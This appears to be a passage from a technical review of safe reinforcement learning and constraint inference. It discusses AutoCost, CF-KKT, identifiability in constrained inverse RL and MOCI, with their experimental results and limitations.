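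In theory, an agent with a hard constraint on the failure set doesn't need to be given the tube. Entering the tube leads to a violation and the budget is zero, so the best policy stays out. In practice, the training algorithms fail to learn this policy. *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested two standard methods, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and the Lagrangian version of PPO, in Safety Gym with the true cost function and a budget of zero. Both still violated the constraint after training converged.

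Stricter budgets were not a general solution. With a budget of −1, which no policy can meet, CPO stopped violating the constraint but lost much of its reward, and the Lagrangian method behaved much as before. He et al. then assigned a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. The Lagrangian method came close to zero violations with satisfactory reward, but CPO's reward fell sharply.

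They concluded that the cost function itself needed redesigning, and automated the work with an evolutionary search. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 parameters that received the robot's hazard-sensor readings and produced an extra cost, which they added to the original one. In every generation they did the following:

1. Train one agent with each of the two algorithms for all 50 candidates.
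2. Rank the candidates by the agents' true violations, and keep the best five. If more than five candidates had no violations, keep the five with the highest reward.
3. Randomly alter the survivors' parameters to create the next 50 candidates.

The winning cost eliminated violations for both algorithms in the task used for the search and in three others with a different goal, a different type of hazard, or both. It also worked on a wheeled robot. On a four-legged robot, only the Lagrangian method reached zero violations with meaningful reward, because CPO never learned that task. The extra safety usually lowered the reward.

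A map of the winning cost shows that it penalizes the robot for being next to a hazard, before any violation. The penalized region resembles a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, although He and colleagues don't make the comparison and the search did not compute that set. This margin around hazards also compensates for errors in training. The agents still did not reduce the enlarged cost to its budget of zero, but the remaining cost no longer included any true violations. A margin set by hand could also eliminate true violations, but with considerably lower reward.

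So an algorithm can enforce one constraint much better than another even when the two have identical best policies. That is a reason to learn something like the tube, at least for a system whose dynamics won't change. AutoCost doesn't help with unknown hazards, though, because step 2 requires somebody to count the true violations.

### Learning without unsafe data

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published CF-KKT, a method that finds examples of constraint violations among hypothetical changes to the expert's actions. It requires an optimal expert, accurate predictions, and a known reward that varies smoothly.

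CF-KKT recovered the shape of hidden obstacles fairly well in four simulated mazes. Zhang and colleagues divided the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions by the total area that either covered, so a perfect match would score 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier offline method.

In each of five robot tasks, at least 92 per cent of the imagined stretches of behaviour that the method kept violated the true constraints, which it never used. Looking several steps ahead was essential for some constraints. For example, the HalfCheetah robot must not go too far back, and changing an action affects its speed well before its position. None of the stretches for that robot violated the constraint at the first step, but 83 per cent did by the 24th.

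These figures show that CF-KKT seldom reports a violation that isn't there, but they don't measure how many real hazards it misses. Its selection rule keeps a changed stretch only if the predicted reward is higher, so the flooded tunnel would go undetected, as it did in the feasible cost set. Some of the test tasks also favoured the method. In two of them, the reward increases with forward speed and the constraint limits that speed, so attempts to earn more reward tend to violate it.

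The claim to need no unsafe data applies only to learning the constraint. In the robot tests, Zhang and colleagues trained the final agents partly on recordings from policies that might have been unsafe, after removing the steps that the learned constraint classified as violations. They did this to match the procedure of the methods they compared against.

### When the reward is unknown

All of this assumes that the learner knows what the expert was trying to achieve. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) studies the reverse problem, in which the constraints are known and the reward isn't. In one example, an expert repeatedly chooses between actions A and B. B is worth 2 more than A, and the expert follows the exponential model, so better choices are more likely but not certain. The expert would choose B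 88 per cent of the time without a constraint, but a safety rule caps B at 75 per cent, so the expert chooses it exactly that often.

Someone who sees the expert choose B 75 per cent of the time and knows about the cap can conclude only that B is worth at least 1.10 more than A (the natural logarithm of 3, because the expert chooses B three times as often). The expert would behave the same way whether the advantage were 2 or 200. Someone who doesn't know about the cap would conclude that the advantage is exactly 1.10. That estimate reproduces the behaviour perfectly, but if the cap is lifted, it predicts that the expert will choose B 75 per cent of the time instead of the correct 88.

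The general theorem has the same form. In an unconstrained problem with a randomness bonus, behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping, which moves reward between successive states without changing the best policy. When the expert is at the limit of a constraint, the reward is even more ambiguous, because adding any positive multiple of that constraint's cost to it keeps the expert's behaviour optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved that a learned reward carries over to slightly different dynamics and arbitrary new limits only if the learner has identified it up to a constant.

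Prior knowledge about where rewards can occur removes much of the ambiguity. In a grid of 36 cells with two known constraints, the researchers learned a reward and then tested it with the constraints lifted. They compared how often the resulting agent and the true expert would take each action in each cell, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2 (no overlap). The difference was practically zero when only the 20 border cells could carry a reward, and 0.02 when any cell could. Methods that ignored the constraints during learning had differences of 0.24 and 0.28. All of these results used the expert's exact frequencies, so they exclude the errors that limited recordings would add.

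### Experts with different objectives

In real data the reward may also vary from one expert to the next, without labels to show who wanted what. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, published a method for this case in May 2026. MOCI, as they call it, extends the maximum-likelihood approach of Scobee and Sastry and repeats three steps:

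1. Estimate the probability that each recording came from each type of expert.
2. Adjust each type's reward to fit the recordings that probably belong to it.
3. Add forbidden states one at a time, as in the original method, but judge each by all the recordings together.

The method assumes that the constraints are hard and the same for everyone, that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that somebody specifies the number of types in advance.

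In the main test, ten recordings came from an expert who liked walking on grass and ten from one who liked rocks. Water squares were off limits to both. MOCI identified both preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several harmless squares that neither expert had visited. On a five-by-five grid, its average squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for ICRL, both of which assume a single kind of expert.

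Distinguishing the two types of expert doesn't seem to be the main reason for MOCI's lead. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with only one type across 50 sets of demonstrations, its error rose only from 0.023 to 0.027, much less than the variation between sets. The advantage may instead come from fitting a reward to the recordings, which the other two methods don't do. Both experts also appear to have disliked water, so they would have had reason to avoid it even if it had been permitted. A harder test would forbid something the experts wanted.

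### Mistaken rewards and careless experts

The example with A and B also shows how a mistaken reward corrupts a learned cost. The behaviour determines only B's reward advantage minus the cost that the constraint puts on B, which is 1.10. An observer who knows that B is worth 2 more than A infers a cost of 0.90. One who believes that B is worth 3 more infers 1.90, and one who believes it is worth 1.10 more infers no constraint at all. If the observer believes that B is worth only 0.5 more, the expert seems to choose B too often, and the observer naturally concludes that the constraint puts a cost of 0.60 on A, when it actually applies to B.

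Carelessness can have the same effect. Suppose there is no cap and B is worth 2 more, but the expert chooses more randomly than the observer assumes, with a weight of 1.82 on the randomness bonus instead of 1. That expert also chooses B 75 per cent of the time, so a careless expert with no cap can produce the same recordings as a careful one who obeys a cap.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much errors in the reward affect CF-KKT by replacing the true reward with a neural network's prediction of it. The table gives violations per 1,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

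| Robot task | True reward | Network matching reward values | Network also matching reward slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, joint limits | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

Violations increased in every task, and on the second task CF-KKT lost its whole advantage over ICSDICE, which had 82.3. The method depends on the reward's slope, meaning how the reward changes when a state or action changes slightly. A network can predict the reward accurately and still get its slope wrong. Also training the network on the slopes helped in all five tasks, but this required the true reward's formula, which makes the network unnecessary.

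Kim and colleagues tested careless experts by adding random noise to every action of a simulated robot that had to obey a speed limit or stay on one side of a line. Their method no longer recovered the limits exactly, but the agents it trained earned more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe. This fits their theory, which requires the expert to be safe but not optimal. However, the noise was the same everywhere, and an expert who consistently avoids one harmless corridor would be much harder to tell apart from one obeying a rule.

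A lapse in the other direction, where an expert enters a forbidden state, can make MOCI miss a real constraint, because MOCI, like the method of Scobee and Sastry, never forbids a state that any expert has visited. If each expert has a 1 per cent chance of stepping on a given forbidden square, the chance that at least one does is about 10 per cent with ten experts and 87 per cent with 200. Pooling demonstrations is the best protection against banning too much, but it therefore also makes such a method more likely to miss real constraints. The method of Kim and colleagues can better tolerate an occasional lapse because it limits each expert's average cost.
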